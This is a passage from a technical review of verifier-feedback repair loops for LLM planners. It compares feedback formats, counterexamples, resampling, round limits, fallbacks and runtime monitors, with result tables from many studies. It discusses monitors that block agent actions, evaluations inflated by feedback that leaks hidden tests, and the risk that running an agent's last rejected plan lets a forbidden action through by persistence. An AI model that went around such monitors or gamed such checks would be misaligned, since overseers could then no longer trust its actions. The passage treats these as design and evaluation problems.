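Ray and Goyal (2026) separated the parts of a message more carefully in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*. They generated 50 games in TextWorld, a text-adventure simulator, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it from the start of the game. The model had four calls in total to write a winning plan.

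In one game, the model's plan was to go east, open the chest and take the spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The next prompt always contained the rejected plan, plus one of four kinds of feedback:

- **Raw error:** "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." (The program counts from zero.)
- **Location and rejected command:** named fields that identify the position in the plan and the command "open chest".
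- **Full information in prose:** the location, the rejected command and up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point.
- **Full information in named fields:** the same details as a structured record, with a label for the type of error.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 14 of 50 (28%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 (36%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
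| Full information in prose | 35 of 50 (70%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Full information in named fields | 36 of 50 (72%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Most of the gain came from the permitted commands. When Ray and Goyal added them to the structured record, the success rate rose by 36 percentage points for Qwen and 40 for Llama. Feedback written as prose worked about as well as feedback in named fields, although the named fields led to somewhat fewer calls.

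The location and the rejected command did little on their own, perhaps because they added almost no new information. The raw error already gave the command's number, and the model could look the command up in the rejected plan, which was in the prompt. A location might still help a model that would otherwise be told only that its plan was rejected.

The repaired plan in the spork game suggests that the list also worked so well because it supplied the game's exact wording, not only a valid move. The model replaced "open chest" with "examine type 4 chest", which was permitted but unnecessary, and changed "take spork" to "take spork from type 4 chest", a command copied from the list. A robot planner whose prompt already contains every action name would probably gain less from such a list.

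Permitted actions also don't guarantee progress. When Qwen was given full information in prose, only two of its 50 games ended with an invalid command, compared with 35 when it was given the raw error. But 13 others ended without a win, presumably mostly because its commands were valid but didn't bring it closer to winning.

More attempts helped only if the message contained something the model could use. On 15 of the games, Qwen solved four with the raw error, whether it had four, six or eight calls. With full information in named fields, it solved 11, 11 and 12. When Ray and Goyal added randomness to Qwen's answers, it still did better with the fields, solving 14 to 16 of 20 games over three runs, compared with five or six with the raw error.

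The two models are small and date from 2024, and real plans are usually longer than four commands. The experiment also compared the messages only with one another. It had no condition in which the model started afresh, so it doesn't show whether any message works better than resampling.

### What a counterexample adds

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested counterexamples using 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which they translated into logical formulas. They prepared 65 questions, each describing the machine's condition and asking what the machine must do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, and an SMT solver accepted an answer only if it followed from the requirements. After a rejection, the model had up to five more attempts.

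| Feedback after a rejection | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted in the end | Rejected answers later fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| Generic rejection | 53.8% | 58.5% | 10.0% |
| Violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| Violated requirements and counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% | 97.1% |

Adding the counterexample raised final accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, or 12 of the 65 questions. The effect is large, but there are good reasons to expect a smaller one for plans.

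The most important difference is that these counterexamples can contain the correct answer. Suppose a requirement says that the alarm must sound if more than 400 mL has been infused during a bolus, a single large dose. A question describes a bolus of 450 mL, and the model answers that the alarm stays off. The solver then looks for a state that obeys every requirement but contradicts the answer. Any such state has the alarm on, so the model only has to copy that value. A counterexample to a plan instead shows the rejected plan going wrong. For draft 2, it shows an open fridge and a lit stove, and the model still has to work out which action to add and where.

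The questions also concern a single state, and their formulas have no temporal operators, so a correction can't come too late, as TurnOff can in the kitchen. The model ran at temperature zero, which makes it choose its most likely answer every time, so repeated attempts without feedback mostly produced the same answer. The 55.4% is therefore a poor estimate of what resampling would achieve.

Counterexamples have also worked in classical planning, though for programs rather than plans. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a Python function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A simple robot or program can follow the function by always taking an action that lowers the estimate, unless it reaches a state where no action does. A verifier searched small training tasks for such a state. If it found one, it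 returned the state, its estimate, the estimates for every state one action away, and all the earlier functions and their failures.

The loop needed 3.4 functions per domain on average, and the final functions solved about 623 of 900 larger test tasks without backtracking. When Pereira and colleagues replaced the counterexample with a report of which task had failed and how many states the search had examined, the functions solved only 412 tasks without backtracking. Part of this difference may come from the stated goal rather than the feedback, since only the counterexample prompt defined the property the function needed.

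A single counterexample can improve such a function for every task in the domain, whereas a repair to one salmon plan fixes only that plan. In one case, the first function failed to recognise that two blocks were each in the other's way, and the state that exposed this error led to a general test for circular dependencies.

### Feedback against resampling

A repair loop gives the model more attempts as well as feedback. Testing whether the feedback matters requires a baseline in which the model gets the same number of fresh attempts without feedback and the same verifier selects a valid answer.

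Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran this comparison with GPT-4 on four types of problem, with 100 problems of each type. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and in graph colouring it gives connected points different colours. The other two types were Blocksworld and a version of it with disguised names, both checked by VAL. In the feedback conditions, the model had up to 15 rounds and saw all its earlier answers.

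| | One attempt | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts | Bare rejection | First error | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 28% | 42% | 36% | 38% | – |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 40% | 44% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 68% | 72% | 60% | 87% | 83% |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 4% | 9% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 6% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier. They include 25 fresh attempts because these take less compute than attempts with feedback, where the prompt grows every round. A model that fails 15 times with feedback has processed its earlier answers 105 times in total.

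The conclusion fits three of the rows but not ordinary Blocksworld, where reporting the first error solved 87% of the problems and 25 fresh attempts solved 72%. Blocksworld is the closest of the four to a robot's task, since its actions have familiar names and its errors are failed preconditions. Reporting all the errors never did better than reporting only the first, possibly because later errors often follow from the first and disappear once the model fixes it.

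Results for computer programs are similarly mixed. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repaired programs with an equal number of fresh ones. Repair did better when GPT-4 started from more programs and repaired each one fewer times. When it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of resampling, compared with 0.97 times when it wrote two programs and repaired each failure ten times.

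*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) compares feedback with fresh attempts on spatial planning puzzles for models that can read images. With five answers per puzzle, models solved 39.6% of the puzzles when shown pictures of the fault and 36.5% when they started fresh each time. But at an equal budget of 40,000 tokens per puzzle, they solved 40.6% with fresh attempts and 39.1% with feedback, a difference well within the margin of error.

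The pictures helped the model clear the reported fault, which it did in 175 of 417 first revisions, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. However, 132 of those 175 revisions failed somewhere else, so only 43 solved the puzzle. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) describes a similar outcome for diagnostics from VAL, which occasionally rescued a nearly correct plan but did not reliably produce valid ones.

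Feedback did better in two experiments on robot controllers. In *INPROVF*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1-preview invent new skills for robots whose surroundings had changed unexpectedly, for instance because an obstacle had moved into their path. The system found a valid solution in 35 of 36 runs with feedback from a formal verifier, and in 26 without it, under the same limit on iterations.

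Arya and colleagues compared verifier feedback with independent restarts for rule lists that steer a robot across a slippery grid. When a rule list failed the check, the verifier returned the failed requirement, its probability and the states where runs most often went wrong. For each of these states, it also gave the rule that applied, the moves that rule allowed and the immediate risk of every possible move.

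In one case, a rule list's worst-case probability of avoiding a moving obstacle was 0.187, below the required 0.7. The message to the model showed a state in which rule 3 allowed only a move down, which had a 15% chance of ending in a collision. The model then added a condition to rule 3 that excluded such risky moves wherever the rule applied.

| | Verified with feedback | Verified with restarts | Model calls (feedback / restarts) |
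|---|---|---|---|
| Random grids | 91.3% | 77.0% | 55.8 / 56.0 |
| Grids with a shared layout | 89.4% | 75.0% | 36.4 / 42.0 |
| Mars rover scheduling | 100% | 100% | 63.7 / 59.0 |

These results are for maps and settings the model had not seen. The lead of about 14 points on random grids is statistically significant. The lead on grids with a shared layout is just as large, but results there varied much more between runs.

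The budgets match in calls but not in tokens, because the feedback prompts also contain the earlier rule lists and their results. This probably doesn't explain the gap on random grids. A single answer with no further processing reached 76.2% there, so about 55 further calls without feedback gained less than one point.

### Why the results differ

Arya and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on deterministic tasks, where every action has a fixed outcome. Randomness can't fully explain the difference, because feedback also did better in ordinary Blocksworld, which is deterministic, and made no difference in the rover benchmark, where actions can have random outcomes. Several other differences between the experiments probably matter more.

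A correction affects more of the answer in some tasks than in others. In Blocksworld, a model can often fix a failed precondition by inserting or moving a step. In graph colouring, recolouring one point to fix the reported error can easily create a new clash with a neighbour, and the spatial puzzles seem to have the same problem. In a rule list or a Python function, the wider effect can help, because one new condition removes the same mistake from many situations.

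**How likely a fresh attempt is to work.** Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt at a task is valid, r the chance that a repair is valid, and c the cost of a repair measured in fresh attempts. For the same money, the designer can buy one repair or c fresh attempts, so the repair is the better choice if

r > 1 − (1 − p)ᶜ

Suppose a repair takes as much compute as three fresh attempts. To do better than resampling, it has to work more than 14% of the time if each fresh attempt has a 5% chance of success, and more than 78% of the time if that chance is 40%. Resampling is therefore hard to improve on when many different plans would be valid, or when there are so few options that the model soon finds the right one by chance.

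The average p can be misleading, however. GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems at the first attempt. If it had had a 40% chance on every problem, 15 fresh attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of them, but they solved only 68%. On the remaining problems, p must have been close to zero. A diagnostic could help most on these problems, provided that the model can act on it.

Comparing methods at equal numbers of attempts favours feedback, because its longer prompts use more tokens per attempt. In the spatial puzzles, measuring the budget in tokens instead of attempts removed feedback's lead.

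A stronger model may make better use of a diagnostic, but it also writes better fresh plans. Olausson and colleagues found that the two abilities tend to rise together. On a harder set of programming problems, GPT-4 gained more from repair than GPT-3.5 did, while on an easier set the weaker Code Llama gained more than GPT-3.5. The planning experiments used different models on different tasks, so we can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

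For a household robot or a customer-service agent, I expect feedback to be the better option more often than it was in the puzzles, because most of these agents' errors are local and have a clear cause.

A system can also combine the two methods by writing several different plans, repairing each once, and starting over if the repairs fail. The limit on rounds is a separate decision.

### Who writes the explanation

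A formal verifier often returns hard-to-read output, such as a list of variable values. A language model can explain the rejection in plain English, but its explanation may be wrong even when the rejection is right.

If the verifier reports only that draft 2 fails at Open, a language model might explain the failure by saying that the robot needs an empty gripper to open a door, which is true of some one-armed robots. The planner would then send the robot to open the fridge before picking up the salmon. The stove would still be on, so the verifier would reject the new plan for the same reason.

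Stechly and colleagues found many such inventions when GPT-4 criticised its own answers. In graph colouring, it complained about connections that did not exist, and it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. In Blocksworld, it often misstated whether an action's preconditions held. Using GPT-4 as the verifier in the loop lowered success in graph colouring from 16% to 2%. In Blocksworld, it raised success from 40% to 55%, still far below the 87% achieved when the model was given the first error VAL found. Newer models are much better judges, but the fluency of an explanation still doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

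The quality of the explanation affects the repair. In the programming experiments, when Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations of failed tests with explanations by human programmers, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

A program can write the message instead. When no controller can satisfy the rules, the verifier that Meng and colleagues use computes a counterstrategy, a way the surroundings can behave that makes the robot fail whatever it does. Their program searches the counterstrategy for states in which the robot has no valid next move, tests which safety rule blocks it, and inserts the skill and the rule into a sentence template. It also looks for loops in which the robot can move forever without reaching one of its goals, and names that goal. The model gets one or two sentences instead of a large state machine, and each sentence follows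 from the formal result.

Another option is to write the explanations in advance. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) describes room-layout checkers in which a language model writes one message for every point where the code can reject a layout. A designer could review all these messages before the system runs, which is impossible if a model writes a new explanation after each rejection.

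For the kitchen, a template is enough: "Step [number], [action], breaks this rule: [rule in English]. At that point, [facts]." The verifier fills in the number, action and facts from the trace, and a person checks the English version of each rule once. Safety Chip's explanations of broken rules could take the same form.

### Feedback that gives away the answer

In normal use, a verifier that has identified the right action should include it in the feedback, but doing this in an evaluation can make the model look better than it is. If the feedback on draft 2 is "the only action that can still lead to a valid plan is TurnOff stove", the repair mostly measures whether the model can copy, because the lookahead search has already done the planning.

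Even a bare rejection can reveal the answer if there are few options. Stechly and colleagues point out that a model can solve any multiple-choice question with enough rejections, as long as it never repeats an answer. Arya and colleagues avoid both problems by never identifying the best move in their feedback and by measuring success on maps not used in the feedback.

The checks that guide the repair should also differ from those that produce the final score. Ray and Goyal kept them apart in a small experiment with 15 programming tasks. The model could get feedback from one visible test per task, while a hidden set of tests determined the score. Qwen's first answers passed all 15 visible tests, but one answer failed a hidden test. No feedback policy could repair that answer, because the visible test had not found a fault. If the hidden failure had gone into the next prompt, the score might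 have risen to 15 out of 15, but the experiment would not have tested how the system handles a fault that its own verifier misses.

*Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends reporting how detailed the feedback was, which tests the agent could see, how many rounds the agent had, and whether the feedback came from public or hidden tests. The equivalent for plans is to report which rules and states the feedback messages revealed, and to test the finished system on tasks whose verdicts never appeared in a prompt.

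## How much of the plan to redo, and when to stop

The designer has to decide how much of the plan the model should rewrite after receiving the verifier's feedback, how many attempts it gets, and what the system does if none of them passes.

### The repair loop

Nearly every repair system is a version of this loop:

```
history = []
while rounds and tokens remain:
    plan = model(task, rules, history)
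    result = verifier(plan)
    if result is "valid":
        return plan
    if result repeats an earlier one:
        change strategy
    add (plan, result) to history
return fallback(task, history)
```

Ordinary code runs the loop and ends it only with a plan that passed validation or a fallback, so the model can't end it by generating text that calls the plan valid. Ray and Goyal built their TextWorld experiments this way, with external validators controlling both acceptance and the number of calls.

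Researchers call the general form LLM-Modulo, after *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In that design, a language model proposes plans and a set of critics tests them. Each critic is a verifier for one kind of requirement. If the critics are correct, every plan the loop returns is valid, but the loop returns a plan only if the model eventually writes a valid one.

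Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, measured the gain on four scheduling tasks. A format critic first checks that a program can read the answer. Other critics then check the constraints, for example whether a chosen flight exists. A controller combines their feedback into one message and sends it to the model with the original prompt and the last answer. The loop ends when the answer passes every critic or after ten rounds.

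| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings with friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so a plan that passed them was correct by definition. The experiments had no baseline with ten fresh attempts, so the gains combine the effects of feedback and extra tries.

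Deleting options that can never work also helped. If a stay in Los Angeles lasts five days and a flat requires at least seven nights, no valid itinerary can include it, so the system removes the flat from later prompts. This raised GPT-4o's success on itineraries from 21.1% to 36.1%, though GPT-4o-mini gained less than one percentage point. But deleting Open from the robot's options after draft 2 would be a mistake, because opening the fridge is unsafe only while the stove is on.

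*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) ran the loop with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on harder problems and reported the costs. The last column is the extra cost divided by the number of extra problems solved.

| Task | One attempt | Loop | Rounds | Cost per extra problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | $1.06 |
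| Graph colouring | 64% | 94% | 10 | $1.97 |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% | 10 | $3.67 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $9.44 |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $17.58 |

Prices have changed since 2024, but the spread shows how much the value of a loop depends on the task. Running a cheap model for many rounds can also be better value than running a more expensive one once. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% in up to 50 rounds for $2.48, while single attempts by o1-mini reached 94% for $2.70.

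### Which steps to rewrite

LLM-Modulo normally has the model write a whole new plan. This wastes effort if the old plan was nearly right, and the model may break steps that were fine.

*REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) keeps the moves that passed verification. The model writes a short Python program that prints a list of moves, and a verifier replays them up to the first invalid one. A single repair call then gives the model the state at that point, the last four valid moves, the legal actions and the error message, and the model continues from there. The paper compares this repair with one fresh attempt on puzzles where the first plan failed.

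| Model | Puzzles | Solved by continuing | Solved by a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 112 | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 103 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 23 | 60.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning | 226 | 0.0% | 8.4% |

Continuing the failed drafts did best where they had long valid beginnings. Mazaheri therefore proposes starting a fresh draft if less than 15% of the old one was valid, though this rule has so far been only lightly tested.

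A second experiment inserted a wrong action about a third of the way through a correct plan. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning recovered in 59.6% of cases when it continued from the last valid state, and in 94.5% when it had the same information but started over. Gemini's rates were 80.7% and 82.4%. With only the error message, GPT-5.4-mini recovered in 3.1% of cases and Gemini in 20.7%. The models evidently needed to know the last valid state, but they didn't have to continue from it.

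Two drafts of the salmon plan show when the valid steps are worth keeping. In draft 3, the repair can keep every step and only has to add Close.

In draft 2, the steps before the fault are Pick salmon and MoveTo fridge. Both passed their checks, but they take the robot to the dead end where it can no longer reach the stove. The model could write a hundred endings from there and none would pass. The repair has to go back to the last state from which the goal is still reachable, which is the one after Pick salmon:

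| | Steps |
|---|---|
| Keep | Pick salmon |
| Discard | MoveTo fridge, Open, PutIn, Done |
| Write | TurnOff stove, MoveTo fridge, Open, PutIn, Close, Done |

Mazaheri's 15% rule would keep both steps, since they are two of the draft's five steps. But the length of a valid beginning is a poor guide to whether it can be extended to reach the goal. A lookahead search finds the right place to cut. Without one, the system can drop one more step from the end of the kept part after each failed repair. In draft 2, this reaches the right place on the second try.

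The trade-off can be written down. Let d be the chance that the kept steps lead to a dead end, r the chance that the model can finish the plan if they don't, and b the chance that a fresh plan is valid. Keeping the steps is the better choice if

(1 − d) × r > b

With r = 0.6 and b = 0.4, that is true only while d is below one third.

Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, regenerate the whole plan after each rejection because they consider the risk of dead ends too high. For hard tasks, their system splits the goal into sub-goals and plans them in order. If the model fails three times on one sub-goal, the system has it replan the previous sub-goal as well, since the new plan may end in a more useful state.

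The narrowest repair rewrites the steps of a single sub-goal. *SAGE* splits a household task into two to five sub-goals and records which steps belong to each. When a step fails during execution, a program replays the completed steps to work out the current state. The model then rewrites the remaining steps of the failed sub-goal and leaves the later sub-goals unchanged. A repair takes at most two model calls.

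Bui and colleagues tested local repair by injecting one failure into each task. *SAGE* needed an average of 1.18 calls per recovery, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for planners that rewrite all the remaining steps. Across single-goal and multi-goal tasks, those planners used 2.4 to 3.3 times as many calls as *SAGE*. Every method recovered every time, so the injected failures were probably easy, and the test can't show how well local repair works on hard ones. *SAGE* saves calls only during recovery. Over a whole task, it uses about seven times as many tokens as a single-prompt planner, because it makes separate calls to split the task and plan each part.

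Local repair can't fix a fault whose cause lies in an earlier sub-goal. If the sub-goals are "fetch the salmon" and "store it in the fridge", draft 2 fails in the second, but the missing TurnOff belongs in the first. New steps can also break later sub-goals that were valid before, and *SAGE*'s published algorithm checks only the new steps. The system should therefore replay the whole remaining plan after each local repair, which takes almost no computation.

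### Intervening while the model is still reasoning

A repair can begin before the model has finished its draft. *SafeInferCom*, which extracts and checks the plan implied by a model's reasoning so far, has four responses:

| Verdict on the plan so far | Response |
|---|---|
| Valid | Stop the reasoning and return this plan |
| No fault, but goal not reached | Let the model continue |
| Failed precondition or broken rule | Insert the failing step and the reason into the model's reasoning |
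| Same fault at three checks in a row | Ask the model to reconsider its whole approach |

The system makes up to 20 such checks per run. If the model tries to finish with a plan that doesn't reach the goal, the system prompts it to keep going.

Xu and colleagues first ran three versions of a DeepSeek reasoning model, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 500 tasks from five PDDL domains without intervening. When a draft plan had a fault, mostly a failed precondition in these domains, the models changed the existing steps in fewer than 37% of cases on average. Otherwise they left the fault in place and usually just added more steps.

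They also overwrote good plans, but mostly in the elevator domain. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the published percentages imply that this happened in 27 of 32 failures there and two of 54 in the other four domains combined, so overwriting may be a serious problem in some tasks and rare in most.

With intervention, success rates rose:

| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B | Output tokens, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
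| One attempt | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% | 1,955 |
| Stop at the first valid plan, no feedback | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% | 1,920 |
| Ordinary refinement, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% | 2,290 |
| *SafeInferCom* | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% | 2,337 |
| *SafeInferCom* and refinement | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 2,119 |

Stopping at the first valid plan accounts for more than half of *SafeInferCom*'s gain over one attempt with the largest model, but less than a quarter with the 14-billion-parameter model. With the 14-billion model, ordinary refinement did better than *SafeInferCom* alone. Combining *SafeInferCom* with refinement gave the highest success rate at every model size and used fewer tokens than refinement alone. With the largest model, the combination was also the fastest method, averaging 116 seconds per task compared with 151 for refinement. The comparison has no baseline of three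 fresh attempts, so some of the gain from refinement may come from the extra tries.

In VirtualHome, the combination raised the largest model's success rate from 34% to 61% but used about six times as many tokens as a single attempt.

The extraction step matched human readings of the reasoning at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints. Mistakes can cause misleading feedback, but they can't let a bad plan through, because the system returns the same extracted plan that the verifier accepted. A more practical obstacle is that the designer has to be able to pause the model, read its reasoning and insert text, which commercial providers rarely allow.

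### How many rounds to allow

Many systems stop after about three rounds, often without a stated reason. That limit is about right for software. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) finds that the first three to four repairs bring most of the achievable gain in code generation, test generation and code translation. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), the first repair gave each of the seven models its largest gain, up to 9.8 percentage points, and repairs after the second added little.

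Planning tasks can justify a higher limit on rounds. With o1-preview, success on long Blocksworld problems levelled off only after seven rounds. In the *SafePilot* experiments, GPT-4o solved more Blocksworld problems with a limit of 30 rounds than with 20 or 10, and the difference grew with the number of blocks. To set the limit, a designer can record the share of tasks reaching each round that get a valid plan in that round. If a round costs two cents and a finished task is worth a dollar, another round is worthwhile as long as this share is above 2%.

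These figures assume the verifier is right. If the verifier is a language model that sometimes rejects good plans, extra rounds can do harm, because "repairing" a valid plan may break it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tests this in eight settings, including mathematics, programming and tool calls, by repairing every answer, valid or not. The share of valid answers fell with each round in six settings, stayed flat in one and rose in one. In those six, repairing a valid answer broke it 62% to 94% of the time.

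Let b be the probability that the current plan is valid, α the chance that a repair fixes an invalid plan, and β the chance that it breaks a valid one. Another repair helps on average only if

(1 − b) × α > b × β

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the system should stop repairing once the plan's estimated probability of being valid exceeds 20%. An exact verifier avoids the problem because it never sends a valid plan back for repair.

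### Repeated errors and cycles

A loop can use up its rounds without making progress. Xu and colleagues saw models repeatedly move a block before clearing the one on top of it, despite feedback.

The model can also alternate between two faults. In the kitchen example, it could add Open to draft 1, then delete it when the verifier rejects draft 2, and so reproduce draft 1. A prompt that contains only the latest plan and its error makes this likely, particularly at temperature zero.

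The remedy is to show the model both rejections together: PutIn needs an open fridge, and the fridge must not be open while the stove is on. The model can then work out that the stove has to be turned off first. Gundawar and colleagues found that including more of the earlier failed plans raised accuracy in calendar scheduling, with little further gain beyond ten plans. Adding the critics' comments on those plans made no significant difference, but calendar scheduling has only one kind of fault. The reasons for rejection probably matter more when the model is caught in a cycle between two rules.

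If the fault returns anyway, the system can clear the history and ask for a fresh plan, because failed attempts in a prompt can make a model's later attempts worse. In a theorem-proving experiment in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), DeepSeek-Prover did 56.5 percentage points worse with repair than with independent attempts on problems where the first attempt had failed. However, a fresh start barely helped on the slippery grids that Arya and colleagues used.

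Restarts and rollbacks need their own limit. The published *SafePilot* algorithm counts failures on each sub-goal but not how many times it goes back to the previous one. If the model keeps writing the same plan for the previous sub-goal, the system reaches the same dead end and goes back again indefinitely. A single budget for the entire task, in tokens or minutes, prevents this.

### Tasks that no plan can satisfy

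Some loops fail because no valid plan exists, as in the salmon task once the stove has to stay on for the soup. The model will produce some drafts that break the soup rule and others that break rule 1, which looks just like an ordinary cycle.

Models have been poor at recognising impossible tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with contradictory goals. It identified 27% of them as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19%, and wrote a full plan for the other 54%. On a version with disguised names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Newer models may do better, but a model's claim that a task is impossible still doesn't prove that it is.

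An exhaustive search that finds no plan proves that none exists, and in a domain as small as the kitchen, a program can finish the search before the model writes its first draft. In larger domains, the search may run out of budget before it finishes. The system then has to treat the result as "no plan found", which is weaker than "no plan exists".

### What to do when the budget runs out

The designer can choose among several fallbacks, which suit different tasks:

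| Fallback | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A situation in which doing nothing is safe | The task stays undone |
| Ask a person | Someone who can judge the question | Slow, and people may approve what they can't check |
| Classical planner | A complete formal description | Can't use facts or goals missing from it |
| Partly verified plan under a monitor | Rules that a monitor can enforce at each step | The agent may get stuck halfway |

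The simplest choice is to refuse, as *SafePilot* does. The refusal should include the last diagnostic, so the user learns that the soup rule is blocking the plan and can decide whether the soup matters more than the fish.

Asking a person works only if that person can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) compares repeated human prompting to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. A person who knows the answer can steer the model towards it without noticing, and a person who doesn't know it can't check the plan. The system should therefore ask people about facts and preferences, such as "May I turn the stove off for two minutes?", and let the verifier check whether the plan is valid.

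A classical planner is often a strong fallback. Fast Downward solved all 500 tasks in the *SafeInferCom* experiments, and it took about an eighth of a second per problem on the standard problems that o1-preview attempted. If the full problem description exists and the planner is that fast, running the planner first makes more sense than saving it for last. If only the domain file exists, the model can write the task file, as in *SokoBench* (2026), where a parser checks the file before a planner solves the puzzle. This was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone, and if the task file is wrong, the planner's solution won't be for the intended task. Planners also failed on many of the tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set.

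*SOTERIA*, which takes the last route in the table, adds the unproved rules to the agent's prompt as warnings and uses a monitor to check each call before it runs. The monitor keeps the agent from breaking a rule, but it can't ensure that the agent finishes the task. If the robot ran Draft 2 under a monitor, it would end up in front of a closed fridge with a fish in its gripper. This fallback is reasonable when the early steps only read data or are easy to reverse.

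### Why the last proposal must not run by default

Some loops use the latest plan after n attempts. With an exact verifier, any plan used this way is known to be invalid, even though it has been through several rounds of correction.

Suppose 80% of first drafts are valid and repair raises the share to 95%. If the system runs the last proposal when repair fails, one task in 20 runs a plan the verifier has just rejected. That is fewer bad plans than with unchecked planning, but there is no longer a guarantee that every plan the system runs has passed the verifier. These are also the tasks on which the rules and the request conflict most, so the violations may be worse than average. Anyone who wants a forbidden action can get it by keeping the model proposing that action until the attempts run out.

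In *SAGE*'s published planning algorithm, the model revises a faulty sub-goal up to a fixed number of times, and the program adds the result to the plan without checking the final revision. A run-time gate can still block an infeasible step, but the robot may already have carried out the steps before it. *REPOT* returns the valid beginning of the plan when its budget runs out. This is useful for scoring puzzles, but a controller that ran the valid part of draft 2 would drive the robot into the dead end. The return value should therefore carry a label that the controller must check, and the controller should run only plans marked "valid" and otherwise follow an explicit fallback.

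### Recovering after a blocked action

Discarding a plan before execution wastes only tokens. Once the agent has begun, its completed steps have changed the environment, so if the monitor blocks the fourth action, the repair has to start from the state that the first three produced.

The system has to find out what that state is. *SAGE* reconstructs it by replaying the completed steps, which works only if those steps had their expected effects. Suppose the robot follows draft 4, opens the fridge and drops the salmon. The replayed state would still show the salmon in the gripper, so the obvious repair would be to try PutIn again. A camera or gripper sensor would show that the salmon is on the floor.

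The repaired plan must also meet obligations left over from earlier steps. The office rule in *SOTERIA* requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. If a block interrupts the agent between the write and the read, and the verifier checks the new plan with an empty log, the plan will pass even if it omits the read. The verifier should therefore keep the log and the state of every automaton when the model replans.

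Agents often can't recover after an action is blocked, as in the customer-service study that Dantas and colleagues describe. In the system that He and colleagues built, a blocked agent can look for another permitted branch in its list of remaining steps. If there is none, it has to work out a way forward from the plan and the reason for the block. In their airline tests, adding the monitor to a system with verified plans reduced violations to zero. The share of tasks completed rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. With 50 tasks per model, the rise amounts to three tasks.

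Rewriting the remaining steps doesn't help if an earlier action has made the goal unreachable. Suppose a customer wants to change flights. The agent cancels the old booking, and the monitor then blocks the new one because the payment card isn't in the customer's profile. The agent may not be able to restore the old booking, and the seat may be gone. If the agent had checked the card and tried to make the new booking before cancelling, the customer would still have the old one. Plans should therefore put lookups and checks first and irreversible actions as late as the rules allow.

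For each step, the verifier can also test whether the agent could stop safely right after it. In draft 4, the robot can stop at any point before it opens the fridge, and after that it only has to close the door first. Once the salmon is on the floor, the robot can't achieve the original goal, because Pick works only at the counter, but it can still close the fridge and call for help. If a step leaves no safe way to stop, such as an irreversible payment, a person should approve it before it runs.

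## Success and safety rates with and without checking

Checking a plan is worth the effort if agents then complete more tasks without breaking a rule. Researchers have tested this on household robots, robot arms and customer-service agents. Their results range from almost no benefit to more than twice as many safely completed tasks, partly because the studies counted different things.

### What to count

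The success rate is the share of tasks the agent completed, even if it broke a rule. Conformance is the share in which it broke no specified rule, whether or not it finished. The safe success rate is the share it completed without breaking a rule, and the unsafe success rate is the share it completed while breaking at least one.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, write the last two as formulas. Over n tasks, Rᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i, Vᵢ is 1 if it broke a rule during that task, and both are otherwise 0:

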